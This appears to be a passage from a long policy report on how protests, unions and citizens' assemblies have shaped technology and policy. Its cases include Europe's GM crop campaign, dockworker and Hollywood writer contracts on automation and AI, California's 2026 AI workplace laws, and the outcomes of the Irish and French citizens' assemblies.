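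A 2015 law settled the dispute by letting member states ban a GM crop on grounds other than safety, such as land use or the effect on farming. Seventeen countries and four regions, including Scotland and Wales, used it in the first year. The only GM crop still grown commercially in the EU is an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, and most of it is grown in Spain. In 2018 it covered about 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million hectares of GM crops in the United States.

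### Why the campaign won less in the United States

American activists made many of the same arguments, but GM crops were already common in the United States when the controversy arrived, so the activists were the ones asking for change. The Food and Drug Administration had decided in 1992 that most GM foods needed no special approval or label, and by 1999 about half of American soybeans were GM.

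Five European governments had halted approvals for the whole European Union, but no American state could do the same for the United States. In one comparison of lobbying, companies and citizens' groups in Europe each got their way about 60 percent of the time, while in the United States companies succeeded 89 percent of the time and citizens' groups 40 percent. Americans had also not lived through the British beef scandal, in which ministers insisted that beef was safe until they admitted in March 1996 that mad cow disease had probably infected people.

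The European mechanism also worked in America, though, when a few large buyers feared for their brands. Monsanto, the largest GM seed company, stopped selling an insect-resistant potato in 2001 after McDonald's and big potato processors rejected it. In 2004 it shelved a GM wheat, partly because buyers in Europe and Japan had said they wouldn't take it.

Campaigners later tried to win labels, which would have let American shoppers put the same pressure on other products. In California, food and seed companies heavily outspent them, and voters narrowly rejected mandatory labeling in 2012. Vermont passed a labeling law in 2014 that took effect on July 1, 2016. Later that month, Congress replaced it with a weaker national rule that preempted state laws and let companies put the information behind a scannable code.

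### Harrison's study of the protests

In 2023, during a summer research project with the Existential Risk Alliance, Charlie Harrison studied the GM protests to find out whether protest could bring about an American pause in AI development, and which messages and tactics would work best. The study drew on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six expert historians. Harrison disclosed having taken part in several AI protests.

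Much of the study concerns "trigger events", shocking and widely reported incidents that turn public attention to a problem. Harrison identifies three: the mad cow scandal, the arrival of GM crops in Europe in 1996, and the announcement in February 1997 of Dolly the cloned sheep. Neither mad cow disease nor Dolly had anything to do with GM food, but opposition to it rose between 1996 and 1999, from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Harrison attributes this rise more to the hostile tone of news coverage than to its quantity.

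Greenpeace linked mad cow disease (BSE) to GM food in a July 1997 report titled "From BSE to Genetically Modified Organisms", which *Biotechnology in Crop Protection Public concerns* (2022) describes. Because Greenpeace was already campaigning on GM crops, it could make use of the scandal, much as German activists were ready when the Chernobyl reactor exploded.

Harrison found no GM protest of the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Small, theatrical actions, such as occupying Monsanto's offices in superhero costumes, were enough. This was because the movement had allies in government, notably the Green parties, and a broad coalition of consumer, farming and religious groups. Harrison thinks the supermarket campaigns reinforced a political shift that national bans had begun in 1997. That explanation fits Austria better than Britain, where retailers acted before the government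 did.

Harrison concludes that the movement succeeded by talking about injustice more than risk. It named a villain, as in the slogan "Monsatan", and Harrison advises AI protesters to do the same instead of quoting probabilities of extinction. The evidence that talking about injustice worked better is thin, because nobody tested the two messages against each other. The Nuffield working party, writing at the height of the controversy, listed harm to health, damage to the environment and unnaturalness as the main objections, and the first two are about risk.

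In the companion post *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) estimates that protest raised the probability of Europe's moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. If the moratorium had an 80 percent chance with the protests, for example, it would have had a 30 to 50 percent chance without them. Harrison estimates a smaller effect on Germany's nuclear phase-out, 10 to 30 points. These are one person's judgments, not calculations, but the ranking is reasonable because the Fukushima disaster gave German politicians another reason to change their minds, while no accident had shown GM food to be dangerous.

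### Was the movement right?

Critics say the movement overrode the science. The major scientific academies have concluded that the GM foods on the market are as safe to eat as conventional ones, and Americans have eaten them for nearly three decades with no good evidence of harm. European farmers gave up real gains. In 2014, the agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies from around the world and found that, on average, GM crops had cut chemical pesticide use by 37 percent, and had raised yields by 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent.

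The gains were larger in developing countries, so the loss matters more there. The Nuffield working party saw a "compelling" moral imperative to make GM crops available to poor countries that want them. Europe's refusal affected such countries because many sell food to Europe. In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia's government rejected American GM maize, citing doubts about its safety and fears for the country's exports.

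The movement's best reply concerns consent and corporate power. In the late 1990s, three companies held about half of the GM seed market, patents let them control what farmers did with the seed, and American exporters mixed GM and conventional beans so that Europeans could not choose between them. CorpWatch's *Scotland* reported that consumer groups at a forum in Edinburgh argued that a "narrow elite" decided which products were safe. Times Higher Education's *Listen to public, GM experts told* (1999) reported that British social scientists made the point more mildly that year, asking scientists to be frank about the limits of their knowledge and to take ethical and political concerns seriously. The environmental worries also had some basis. In the farm-scale trials, the way farmers grew two of the three crops reported in 2003 harmed wildlife.

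These are good arguments for labels and for judging each crop separately. Shoppers bought the tomato paste when it was labeled, which suggests that many wanted a choice rather than a ban. The arguments are much weaker as a defense of wrecking research trials, some of them publicly funded, or of blocking every approval for more than five years. A slow and expensive approval process also undercuts the complaint about corporate power, because it hurts universities and small breeders more than a company like Monsanto. The campaign was right that the public deserved a say but wrong about food safety, and people in poor countries who had no part in the argument bore some of the harm.

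### Gene editing and the law of 2026

Newer techniques such as CRISPR can change a plant's own genes without adding any from an unrelated species. Confédération Paysanne, a French farmers' union, went to court with other groups to bring such plants under the GM rules, and in July 2018 the EU's highest court agreed with them. The judges were interpreting a 2001 law, and the campaigners did not have to win over any ministers.

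It lasted eight years. The European Commission proposed looser rules for gene-edited plants in 2023, and the EU adopted them on June 17, 2026. According to the Commission, they entered into force in July but will apply only from July 17, 2028, and the old GM rules cover gene-edited plants until then.

Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through conventional breeding. They are exempt from most GM rules, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Their seed bags must carry a label, but food made from them need not. Category 2 plants have more extensive changes and still need a risk assessment, an authorization and a label, and member states may still ban their cultivation.

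Opponents said that lawmakers had abolished minimum rights for consumers, breeders and food companies (EUbusiness, *New GMOs*, 2026). Supporters of gene editing wanted the law to go further. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (2026) that edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no route to approval, and that organic farmers may not use edited plants of either category. The law may also apply in Northern Ireland, which still follows some EU rules, and the British government has sent its parliament a memorandum on the law (Defra, *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation*, 2026). England passed its own law to ease the rules on gene-edited plants in 2023.

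Plants that tolerate a weedkiller or produce a known insecticide can't qualify for category 1, however small the edit. Nearly all the GM crops of the 1990s had one or both of these traits.

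## What have unions won over new technology at work?

British supermarkets dropped GM ingredients because shoppers could take their money to another store. A union's members can put similar pressure on an employer by refusing to work. Unlike shoppers and citizens' panels, a union can also sign a contract that an arbitrator or a court will enforce.

### What a union can withhold

Suppose automated cranes would save a group of port employers $200 million a year, and a strike would cost them $40 million a day. A ten-day strike would cost them $400 million, or two years of savings. If the 20,000 strikers each gave up $400 a day, they would lose $80 million in total, a fifth of the employers' loss. Employers who believe the union would hold out that long will do better to give up part of the savings, so the threat of a strike is often enough to win concessions.

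What a union can win depends on how badly the employer needs its workers. Dockworkers can hold up trade by striking, but call-center workers have much less leverage if a chatbot can already answer their calls. New machines can therefore weaken a union as well as cut its members' jobs, so a union has the most leverage before the machines are running. According to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, port employers want automation partly to blunt the effect of strikes.

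A contract also helps unions check that employers keep their promises, a stage that campaigners tend to neglect. Union staff can file a grievance years after the strike, and funding them through members' dues gets around much of the free-rider problem that Olson described. But only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and American law requires employers to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, but generally not over what they produce. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published by the Economic Policy Institute and the AFL-CIO's technology institute in November 2026, argues that Congress should make bargaining easier because contracts have already limited surveillance and protected some jobs from AI. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

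### The dockworkers who sold their work rules

In the 1950s, the contracts of the West Coast dockworkers' union, the ILWU, contained many rules that kept more men at work. A sling load could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds, eight men worked in the hold at each hatch, and cargo that arrived on a pallet often had to come off it and touch the dock before it went aboard. Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, recounts that union leaders saw trucks and railroads taking their cargo and concluded that change was coming anyway. In 1957 they decided informally to let employers buy out the rules.

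The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), negotiated with the dockworkers' union, let employers change working methods, bring in labor-saving machines and cut the basic crew in the hold to four. In return, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million. The fund paid for early retirement and guaranteed a minimum weekly income to men who lost hours because of the changes, but not because of slow trade. Employers also promised not to speed up the work of individual men. If dockworkers stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could reduce their payments to the fund by up to $13,650 a day.

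Hours of work rose at first, from 23.8 million in 1960 to 26.7 million in 1966. The income guarantee looked unnecessary, so the union gave it up in the 1966 contract in exchange for larger retirement payments. Then shipping containers spread, and by 1970 hours had fallen to 19.7 million. The union struck for 134 days in 1971 and 1972, interrupted by a court order that President Nixon obtained, and won back a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week. By 1977 the ports handled nearly three times as much cargo as in 1960, with half the hours of work.

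Keesling estimates that employers saved almost $4.1 billion in labor costs over those years, which makes the first $29 million fund look very cheap. But Keesling assumes that, without the changes, dockworkers would have moved all the later cargo at the 1960 pace, and shippers would surely have sent much of it another way. The men who stayed did well, with labor cost per hour rising from $4.13 to $15.53 while consumer prices about doubled. The guarantees covered only fully registered men, however, so casual workers and the young men the ports never hired got nothing.

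The union changed who shared in the savings from containers, though it probably did not change whether ports adopted them. The bargain continues in today's contract, which allows employers to introduce robotic terminals and accepts that these will displace dockworkers, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract*.

### Norway's data agreements

In the early 1970s, Norwegian metalworkers wanted a say in the design of the computer systems that companies were starting to use to plan production. Hardly anyone outside management understood these systems. The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union began a project with Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had helped invent the programming language Simula. Researchers originally planned to study the systems and write reports, but Nygaard and his colleagues came to think that reports would change little. They decided to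 count only actions by the union and its local branches as results. Members at several factories then studied the systems in their own plants and worked out what to ask for.

Local branches used this knowledge to negotiate "data agreements", which gave workers a right to information about new computer systems before the company installed them. In 1975 the national federations of unions and employers signed a similar general agreement. Workplaces could elect shop stewards for computer systems, much as they already did for time studies. The Working Environment Act of 1977 then gave all employees a right to learn about the systems used to plan their work, to get training in them and to take part in designing them.

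The union didn't need a long strike, partly because conditions favored it. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, point to strong unions, robust worker protections and progressive politics across Scandinavia in those years, so a friendly parliament might have passed some law on the working environment without Nygaard. The rules on computers seem less likely without the project, because they followed demands that local branches had worked out. Unusually, a mass organization and experts were also working for the same side. The union had the leverage to get an agreement, and the researchers helped it decide what the agreement should contain.

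*Bargaining and Participation in Norway* reports that the participation laws of the 1970s, which were meant to promote democracy at work, stayed in place, but that employers and unions increasingly used them to raise productivity.

### The plan Lucas Aerospace refused

Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft systems, did about half its business with the military and eliminated some 5,000 jobs between 1970 and 1975. Shop stewards from its thirteen sites formed a "combine committee" that cut across the usual union structure. In November 1974 they met Tony Benn, the industry secretary, who encouraged them. In January 1976 they published a plan of about 200 pages with 150 products that Lucas could make instead of weapons, including dialysis machines, heat pumps, a vehicle for children with spina bifida and a bus that could also run on rails. This account comes from McLoughlin (2017), *Socially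 Useful Production in the Defence Industry*.

Management answered three months later that defense cuts had barely affected the company and that military aircraft were socially useful too. It refused to deal with the combine committee and referred the plan to its usual consultations with the official unions. The stewards turned to the Labour government, but Benn had moved to another department, and his successors also sent them to the unions. One minister, Les Huckfield, argued that moving a factory from military to civilian work would take about five years, that the new products needed buyers, and that they might take jobs from workers elsewhere who already made similar things. The Trades Union Congress, the national federation, was sympathetic but advised the stewards to approach the company again. McLoughlin judges that the official unions were ultimately the main obstacle.

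The stewards had knowledge and a detailed proposal but very little leverage. A strike threatens an employer that wants to keep production going, and Lucas was already cutting jobs. The plan also asked for much more than the West Coast dockworkers had asked for. Management would have had to let workers choose the products and invest in new markets, where a mistake could ruin the company. Huckfield's objections were reasonable, but the company could have tried one or two of the 150 products, such as heat pumps, which have since become a common way to heat houses.

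Lucas never adopted the plan. Peace groups took it up, and Mike Cooley, one of the plan's leaders, won the Right Livelihood Award in 1981, according to MayDay Rooms.

### The East Coast ports

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts, has resisted automation more firmly than the ILWU. Its 2018 contract prohibited fully automated terminals (Supply Chain Dive, 2018). In October 2024 its members closed ports on both coasts for three days in their first coastwide strike since 1977. Fortune (2025) puts the number of strikers at 45,000, and Labor Notes puts it at 20,000. They returned to work after employers offered a 62 percent raise over six years, which would lift top hourly pay from $39 to $63, and left automation for further talks. The two sides settled that issue in January 2025, a week before the strike could have resumed.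 Nearly 99 percent of voting members approved the contract (Fortune, 2025).

The ban on equipment "devoid of human interaction" stayed in place. If the union and an employer can't agree on a new technology, an arbitrator decides. Employers may keep installing semi-automated cranes, which move part of the way without an operator, but must add one job for each crane, including those already in use. Labor Notes points out that even with the added job, these cranes need less labor than ordinary ones, and that in New Jersey the new jobs will be in maintenance. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it has.

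The contract is stricter about clerical work. In the full text, published by the employers' group USMX (2026), employers agree not to use automation, artificial intelligence or quantum computing for clerical tasks such as recording which containers arrive. The union can ask for an outside audit of any new technology. A terminal that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day into a fund for the workers, and if it refuses to admit the violation, the union may withhold labor. Few AI laws let an affected group trigger penalties so directly.

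The strike deserves only part of the credit. The ban on full automation was already six years old, and politicians helped. President Biden declined to use the emergency power that Nixon had used to interrupt the 1971 strike, and Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly sided with the union on automation. The ILA's president gave Trump "full credit" for the deal, though that may have been flattery. The extra jobs are the clearest gain, and the employers conceded them under the threat of a second strike. Shippers and their customers, who had no part in the talks, will pay for those jobs through higher costs.

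### The Hollywood writers' contract

Film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023, when studios had only begun to try out text generators. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) asked for rules that AI can't write or rewrite scripts, that AI text can't serve as source material, and that studios can't use writers' work to train AI. The union got most of the first two.

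The Writers Guild contract, summarized in WGA (2023), removes the reason to use AI as a cheap first writer. Without these rules, a studio that paid $100,000 for a first draft and $40,000 for a rewrite could have a chatbot produce a bad script, hire a writer to "rewrite" it and save $60,000. The writer might also lose the story credit and the later payments that come with it. Under the contract, text produced by AI doesn't count as literary or source material, so the writer who receives the chatbot's script is legally its first writer and gets the full fee and credit.

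Studios must tell writers if any material they hand over came from AI, and can't make them use AI software. Writers may choose to use it if the company agrees. The companies also promised to meet the Guild to discuss their plans for AI. These terms don't stop a studio from generating scripts, but they remove most of the savings on writers' pay.

The third demand failed. The contract doesn't explicitly forbid studios from using writers' work for training, as LAist noted at the time. It only reserves the Guild's right to argue that the contract or other law forbids this use.

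The next round of bargaining changed little. In April 2026 the Writers Guild and the studios reached a deal within weeks, a surprise after the long fight three years earlier (Fortune, 2026). Members approved it by 4,282 votes to 456, according to the Guild's press office (WGA, 2026), and it runs until May 2030. The 2023 protections remain. A company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must now also notify the Guild, which can ask to discuss the license and any payment for writers, according to the Guild's contract summary (WGA, 2026). The Guild can't veto the license or insist on payment. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the change "slightly more onerous" for the studios.

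The Guild's priority in 2026 was its health fund, for which it won at least $321 million in additional contributions. Its president said the industry was contracting. When studios are making fewer shows, a strike costs them less and frightens writers more, so the Guild was in a worse position to ask for new AI rules than in 2023. The timing of the first contract mattered a great deal because the writers secured their terms while AI scripts were still poor and the studios had little to lose by agreeing.

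Since then the Guild has pursued the issue of AI training mainly outside the contract. In December 2024 it wrote to the heads of seven studios, demanding that they stop AI companies from taking writers' work. According to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Guild joined two briefs in October 2026 supporting The New York Times in its copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI. The Guild is only a supporter in that case, and the outcome depends on judges.

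### California's laws of September 2026

Contracts protect only the workers they cover, so unions also use their members' votes and money to seek laws for everyone. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed five union-sponsored bills on AI at work. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that proposes a bill and helps get it through the legislature. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored or co-sponsored four of the bills, and the state nurses' union sponsored the fifth.

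| Bill | What it does |
|---|---|
| SB 947 | Requires a human to check AI-based decisions to discipline or fire |
| SB 951 | Gives workers more information about layoffs caused by AI, and orders a state study of AI and hiring |
| AB 1331 | Bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms |
| AB 1883 | Bans the use of AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions or collect their neural data |
| AB 1979 | Keeps licensed health professionals in charge of clinical decisions |

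Earlier that month Newsom had signed several other union-backed bills. They bar the California State University from replacing its faculty with AI, require public schools to employ people as staff, and make businesses provide a human customer service agent within 15 minutes of a request.

SB 947, which drew the most attention, covers software that scores, classifies or makes recommendations about people, such as a warehouse system that flags the slowest packers. An employer may not discipline or fire anyone based solely on such software. If the employer relies on it "primarily", a human must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluation or the employee's work, and must drop the software's finding if the evidence doesn't support it. The employee then gets a written notice and can ask for a description of the data used. The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 947*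 (2026).

Employers may try to avoid liability by claiming that the score was only one factor among several. The law partly addresses this, because once the state shows that an employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it didn't primarily rely on it or that it followed the rules. The state labor commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and the penalty is $500 per violation. If checking a case properly takes two hours of a manager's time at $50 an hour, an employer who considers only the penalty saves money by skipping the check whenever the chance of getting caught is below one in five. Courts can also award damages and attorney's fees, which makes skipping the check less attractive. The law takes effect on July 1, 2027, so nobody yet knows how it will work.

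A union and an employer can agree to opt out of the law, but only if their contract explicitly waives it and protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way. This gives unions something to trade, since an employer who dislikes the state's rules has to negotiate an exemption.

The legislature had passed a broader version, SB 7, in 2025, but Newsom vetoed it. He objected to its "unfocused notification" requirements, among other things, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). SB 7 would have made employers warn workers before using such systems on them. SB 947 requires notice only afterwards, and only to employees whom the company has disciplined or fired mainly because of the software. Both bills contained the core rule that a machine can't be the sole basis for firing someone, as another law firm, Fisher Phillips (2026), notes. As first proposed, the layoff bill,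 SB 951, would have required 90 days' notice of layoffs caused by AI, according to the same firm. In its account of the signed version, the federation mentions additional information but no 90-day period.

Employers opposed SB 947. The California Hospital Association fought the bill through a coalition (*Bill Tracker*, 2026), and the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, said companies had spent millions of dollars to defeat the whole package. In the three Senate committees, every recorded vote against the bill came from a Republican (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 947*, 2026). The Assembly passed it 53 to 14.

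Democrats dominate the California legislature, so Governor Newsom was the main veto point in both years. His 2025 veto message provides a baseline for judging the unions' influence, because it showed he was willing to accept some rules on AI firings but not the ones the unions had written. In 2026 they gave him narrower rules. He may also have wanted union support for a possible presidential campaign. Probably no one but the unions would have brought the bill back. They had a draft and a Senate sponsor and were willing to try again, and they got a law with fewer duties for employers than they had wanted.

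### Why American unions disagree about AI

Unions in California could unite behind SB 947 because no union loses work when a manager has to review a firing, but they do not agree on whether companies should build AI infrastructure.

Construction workers are benefiting greatly from data center construction. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that spending on it reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026 and accounted for all the growth in nonresidential construction that month. Excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction in June was nearly 8 percent lower than a year earlier. One electricians' local in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of new apprentices. In March, North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI to train workers, and in April it announced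 a labor agreement for a data center campus that Oracle and OpenAI are building in Michigan. Construction unions have since fought state and federal proposals for data center moratoriums.

The American Federation of Teachers runs an AI training program for schoolteachers with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at the event where Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill for a national moratorium on data centers, but later said the union didn't support one. Teachers need the training, and the partnership may give them real influence over how schools use AI. It also makes the union less likely to campaign against the companies involved.

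On the other side, National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants support the moratorium bill, according to *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026). The disagreement became public in August, when a political coordinator for the Virginia electricians defended data centers in The New York Times. Tyler Turner, president of a union of office workers, replied in The Guardian that labor should oppose them because of the technology they make possible.

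Each side is serving its own members. Electricians would lose work this year if construction halted, while office workers face only a chance of losing their jobs later. The electricians therefore fight harder, as Olson's theory would predict. Many union members also have savings or pensions in a stock market that AI companies have pushed up.

The AFL-CIO can't order its member unions to agree, and opposing data centers could drive out some of its most powerful members. Its leaders have therefore been reluctant to side with the 7 in 10 Americans who oppose an AI data center in their area. Local groups have led that fight, including the ballot campaigns that succeeded in November. A legislator who votes against a data center moratorium can truthfully claim union support. The unions agree mainly on rules for how employers may use AI.

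### Employers and developers

Those rules don't bind the companies that train the models. SB 947 puts duties on employers but not on the developers of the software that scores their workers. The other California laws regulate employers, schools, hospitals and customer service departments. The ILA's ban on AI in clerical work applies to the terminals that signed the contract, and the writers' protections apply to the studios. Even if the Guild had won a complete ban on using scripts for training, it would not have bound a developer that copied the scripts from somewhere else, because that developer has no contract with the Guild.

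Norwegian metalworkers could help design a factory's computer system because the factory was choosing or building it. A company that buys access to a frontier model, however, gets one that its developer has already trained for customers worldwide. Elmqvist and colleagues want to revive the Scandinavian approach for AI, but they concede that no community process can realistically overcome the barriers of capital and scale in training such models, and concentrate instead on the systems that organizations build on top of them.

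Workplace rules could still affect AI developers through their sales. If employers can't fire people based on a score, some will pay less for the software that produces it. But developers can also sell to consumers and to employers in other states, so the rules are likely to have little effect on the models they train.

To put direct pressure on an AI developer, a union would have to withhold something the developer needs. The developers' own staff could do this, but none of these contracts covers them. The building trades could too, because the companies can't expand their computing power without electricians and plumbers. Nonunion contractors could replace only some of these workers. Refusing to wire data centers would slow the companies more than any clause in the writers' contract. But construction unions gain more from the building boom than any other unions, and they would have to turn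 down the work that keeps their members employed.

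## What happens to the recommendations of citizens' assemblies?

The East Coast dockworkers' contract sets a penalty of $10,000 a day for breaking it. A citizens' assembly cannot penalize anyone for ignoring its recommendations, yet governments and councils adopt many of them. Whether the assemblies influenced those decisions depends on what the governments and councils would have done without them.

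### How much do authorities adopt?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has the largest collection of cases. Its *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) covers 289 of them, in which public authorities asked randomly chosen people to deliberate for at least a day. The OECD could find out what happened to the recommendations in only 55. The authority implemented all of the recommendations in 36 percent of those 55 cases, more than half in another 40 percent, and none in 11 percent.

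The 55 cases are probably not typical, because sponsors tend to publicize their successes. If authorities in the other 234 cases implemented nothing, the share that implemented more than half of the recommendations would fall from 76 percent to about 15 percent. The true figure lies somewhere between. The OECD asks for more data, and for research on whether authorities accept only proposals that are cheap or fit their existing plans.

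Most of the panels were also small and local. The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 such processes in 28 countries between 1979 and 2023, and 70 percent of those since 2021 were local or regional. In 2014 Melbourne's council asked 43 residents to help with a ten-year plan worth A$5 billion, and accepted 10 of their 11 recommendations. The council wanted help closing a budget shortfall, so its response is weak evidence of how a national government would treat unwelcome advice.

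Font, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Cherry-picking participation*, avoided much of the problem of missing cases. They sampled 39 participatory processes that Spanish local authorities had run between 2007 and 2011 and selected up to 20 proposals from each. In 2014 they traced the proposals' outcomes through official records and 162 interviews. Of 571 proposals, 35 percent had taken effect in full, and the rest were split about evenly between partial adoption and rejection.

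They then estimated how much various features changed a proposal's chance of full adoption.

| Feature of the proposal | Chance with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians and civil servants both fully supported it | 46% | 17% |
| It challenged existing policy | 26% | 42% |
| It came from participatory budgeting | 51% | 30% |

Expensive proposals also did worse, while the size and wealth of the town made no measurable difference. Font and colleagues conclude that the authorities cherry-picked proposals, and that many of the successful ones would probably have gone ahead without asking the public. The researchers learned about official support partly from interviews held years later, when officials may have remembered supporting whatever the town had built, so the effect of support may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

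Most of these processes were participatory budgets, strategic plans and advisory councils, and few chose participants by lot. But there is no obvious reason a mayor would be less selective with a panel's proposals than with an advisory council's. The result for participatory budgeting is more encouraging. A council sets aside money before residents decide how to spend it, and residents often help oversee the spending.

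### Counting what officials already wanted

Researchers usually measure uptake by comparing a panel's recommendations with later policy documents. If a panel asks for more bus lanes and the next transport plan includes them, the proposal counts as adopted. Vrydagh (2022), in *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation*, shows how much measured uptake depends on what else the researcher checks.

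In 2017 the Brussels regional parliament drew 40 residents by lot to discuss transport, and they produced 74 ideas. At the time, the government was drafting a ten-year mobility plan.

- Of the 74 ideas, 48 (65 percent) had some match in the first version of the plan.
- Only 32 (43 percent) had a full match. The panel had wanted the police to pay more attention to road safety, for example, and the plan merely created a small bicycle unit.
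- Most of those 32 were ideas that the governing coalition or the minister's party had already endorsed in 2014. Only 7 (9.5 percent) were both new to them and fully adopted.

Vrydagh then interviewed seven people who had worked on the plan or its follow-up. The planners couldn't recall learning any new ideas from the panel.

So the panel had almost no influence on the plan's content, although a simple count would put uptake at 65 percent. It had more influence on the politics, where it strengthened officials who already agreed with it. The planners wanted to reduce car traffic, but loud opposition in the press had made them nervous. They could now say that ordinary people wanted the same thing, and one of them called the panel's resolution "a godsend". It helped them get the plan through negotiations between ministers.

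Counting a recommendation as rejected can also be misleading. The panel asked for a road toll only for drivers from outside Brussels, which European law doesn't allow, and the government instead proposed charging all drivers per kilometer.

Claims about results need the same checking as claims about uptake. The OECD credits a 2014 citizens' jury in South Australia with helping to cut deaths and serious injuries by 28 percent, but it measures the fall from a 2012 peak, two years before the jury met.

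### Ireland's vote on abortion

In 1983 Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution. It gave a fetus a right to life equal to the mother's, which prohibited nearly all abortions. Only another referendum could remove it. Campaigners opposed the amendment from the beginning, and their movement grew quickly after October 2012, when Savita Halappanavar, who was miscarrying, died of sepsis in a Galway hospital that had refused her request for an abortion. The Hansard Society's *Bridging representative and direct democracy* recounts that United Nations bodies also pressed for change. The main parties were reluctant to take up the issue, and in 2016 a new government handed it to an assembly of 99 citizens chaired by a judge.

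In April 2017, 87 percent of voting members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly voted to replace or remove the Eighth Amendment, and 64 percent voted to make abortion legal for any reason. After considering the Assembly's report, a parliamentary committee proposed abortion on request up to 12 weeks. On May 25, 2018, 66 percent of voters approved repeal, and that December parliament passed a law similar to the committee's proposal.

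Members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly were considerably keener on changing the constitution than the electorate was. The Assembly vote that corresponds best to the referendum on repeal was 87 percent in favor of change, compared with 66.4 percent in the referendum. Supporters of assemblies often say that the Assembly predicted the result. *Citizens' Assembly behind Irish abortion referendum*, published by Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, puts a different Assembly vote, of 64 percent, beside the referendum result and contrasts both with a 2017 poll in which 23 percent favored legal abortion in all circumstances, but these three figures come from different questions.

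There is little sign that the Assembly changed many votes. *Thirty-sixth Amendment to the Constitution Exit Poll* (McShane, 2018) covered 3,779 voters at 175 polling stations. According to RTÉ, the national broadcaster that commissioned it, 76 percent said they hadn't changed their minds about abortion in the previous five years. People tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, so the real share was probably lower. Two-thirds of voters had heard of the Assembly, and those who had were more likely to favor liberal laws, but they may also have followed the whole debate more closely.

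The Assembly probably mattered more to politicians than to voters. Cautious politicians had been discussing exceptions for rape or fatal fetal abnormalities, but the Assembly recommended something much broader after hearing doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides. De Londras (2018), in *Reforming abortion law*, credits both popular demand and the Assembly with pushing the government toward a referendum. The movement seems to have played the larger part. ConstitutionNet's *The Irish Referendum on Abortion* treats activism as central to the change. Without that activism, the government would have had little reason to convene an assembly on the subject.

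Ireland also offers a rough comparison, since the same Assembly recommended fixed terms for parliament. There were no marches for these, and no referendum followed. The 2015 vote on same-sex marriage likewise followed both the work of an earlier deliberative body and a long campaign. It passed with 62 percent, according to Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study Citizens' Assembly of Ireland* (2026).

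### France's 149 proposals

The French climate convention also resulted from a movement. In November 2018 drivers in yellow vests began blocking roundabouts across France to protest a planned rise in fuel tax, and within weeks the government dropped the increase. A group of activists and academics calling themselves the "citizen vests" then asked President Macron for an assembly, and he announced one in April 2019. He asked its 150 members to find socially fair ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from their 1990 level by 2030, and they made no recommendation on the carbon tax.

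Despite his "without a filter" promise, Macron rejected three of the proposals as soon as the members delivered them in June 2020: a levy on large dividends, a motorway speed limit of 110 kilometers an hour, and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Tallies of what happened to the other 146 vary by source.

The government's 2021 climate bill drew on 46 of the proposals, and ministers said they were carrying out many others through decrees and the budget. The environmental news site Reporterre found in March 2021 that the government had taken up only about 10 percent of the proposals unaltered and had dropped more than half. In 2024, after more measures had taken effect, Alina Averchenkova and colleagues at the London School of Economics found that the government had implemented about a fifth in full and about half in part or by other means. The members themselves, in February 2021,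 gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken up their work.

These counts differ mainly in how they treat partial adoption. The convention proposed banning domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours. The law set the limit at two and a half hours, which ended only a handful of routes. A minister can list this as an adopted proposal, while a convention member can call it a broken promise. The law saves only a small part of the emissions the convention intended to save.

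Macron did try to hold the referendum members had asked for on adding the climate to the first article of the constitution. The Senate, whose consent he needed, insisted on weaker wording, and he gave up in July 2021. The OECD notes that the members had formed an association, "Les 150", to follow what happened to their work. It could criticize the government in the press, but 150 people scattered around the country couldn't threaten any senator's seat.

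The yellow vests had stopped a tax in about three weeks, while the convention spent nine months drafting proposals and got diluted versions of many of them. The comparison is partly unfair, because stopping a tax is easier than passing a climate program. The convention also led to new laws, which the yellow vests mostly didn't seek.

### South Korea's unfinished reactors

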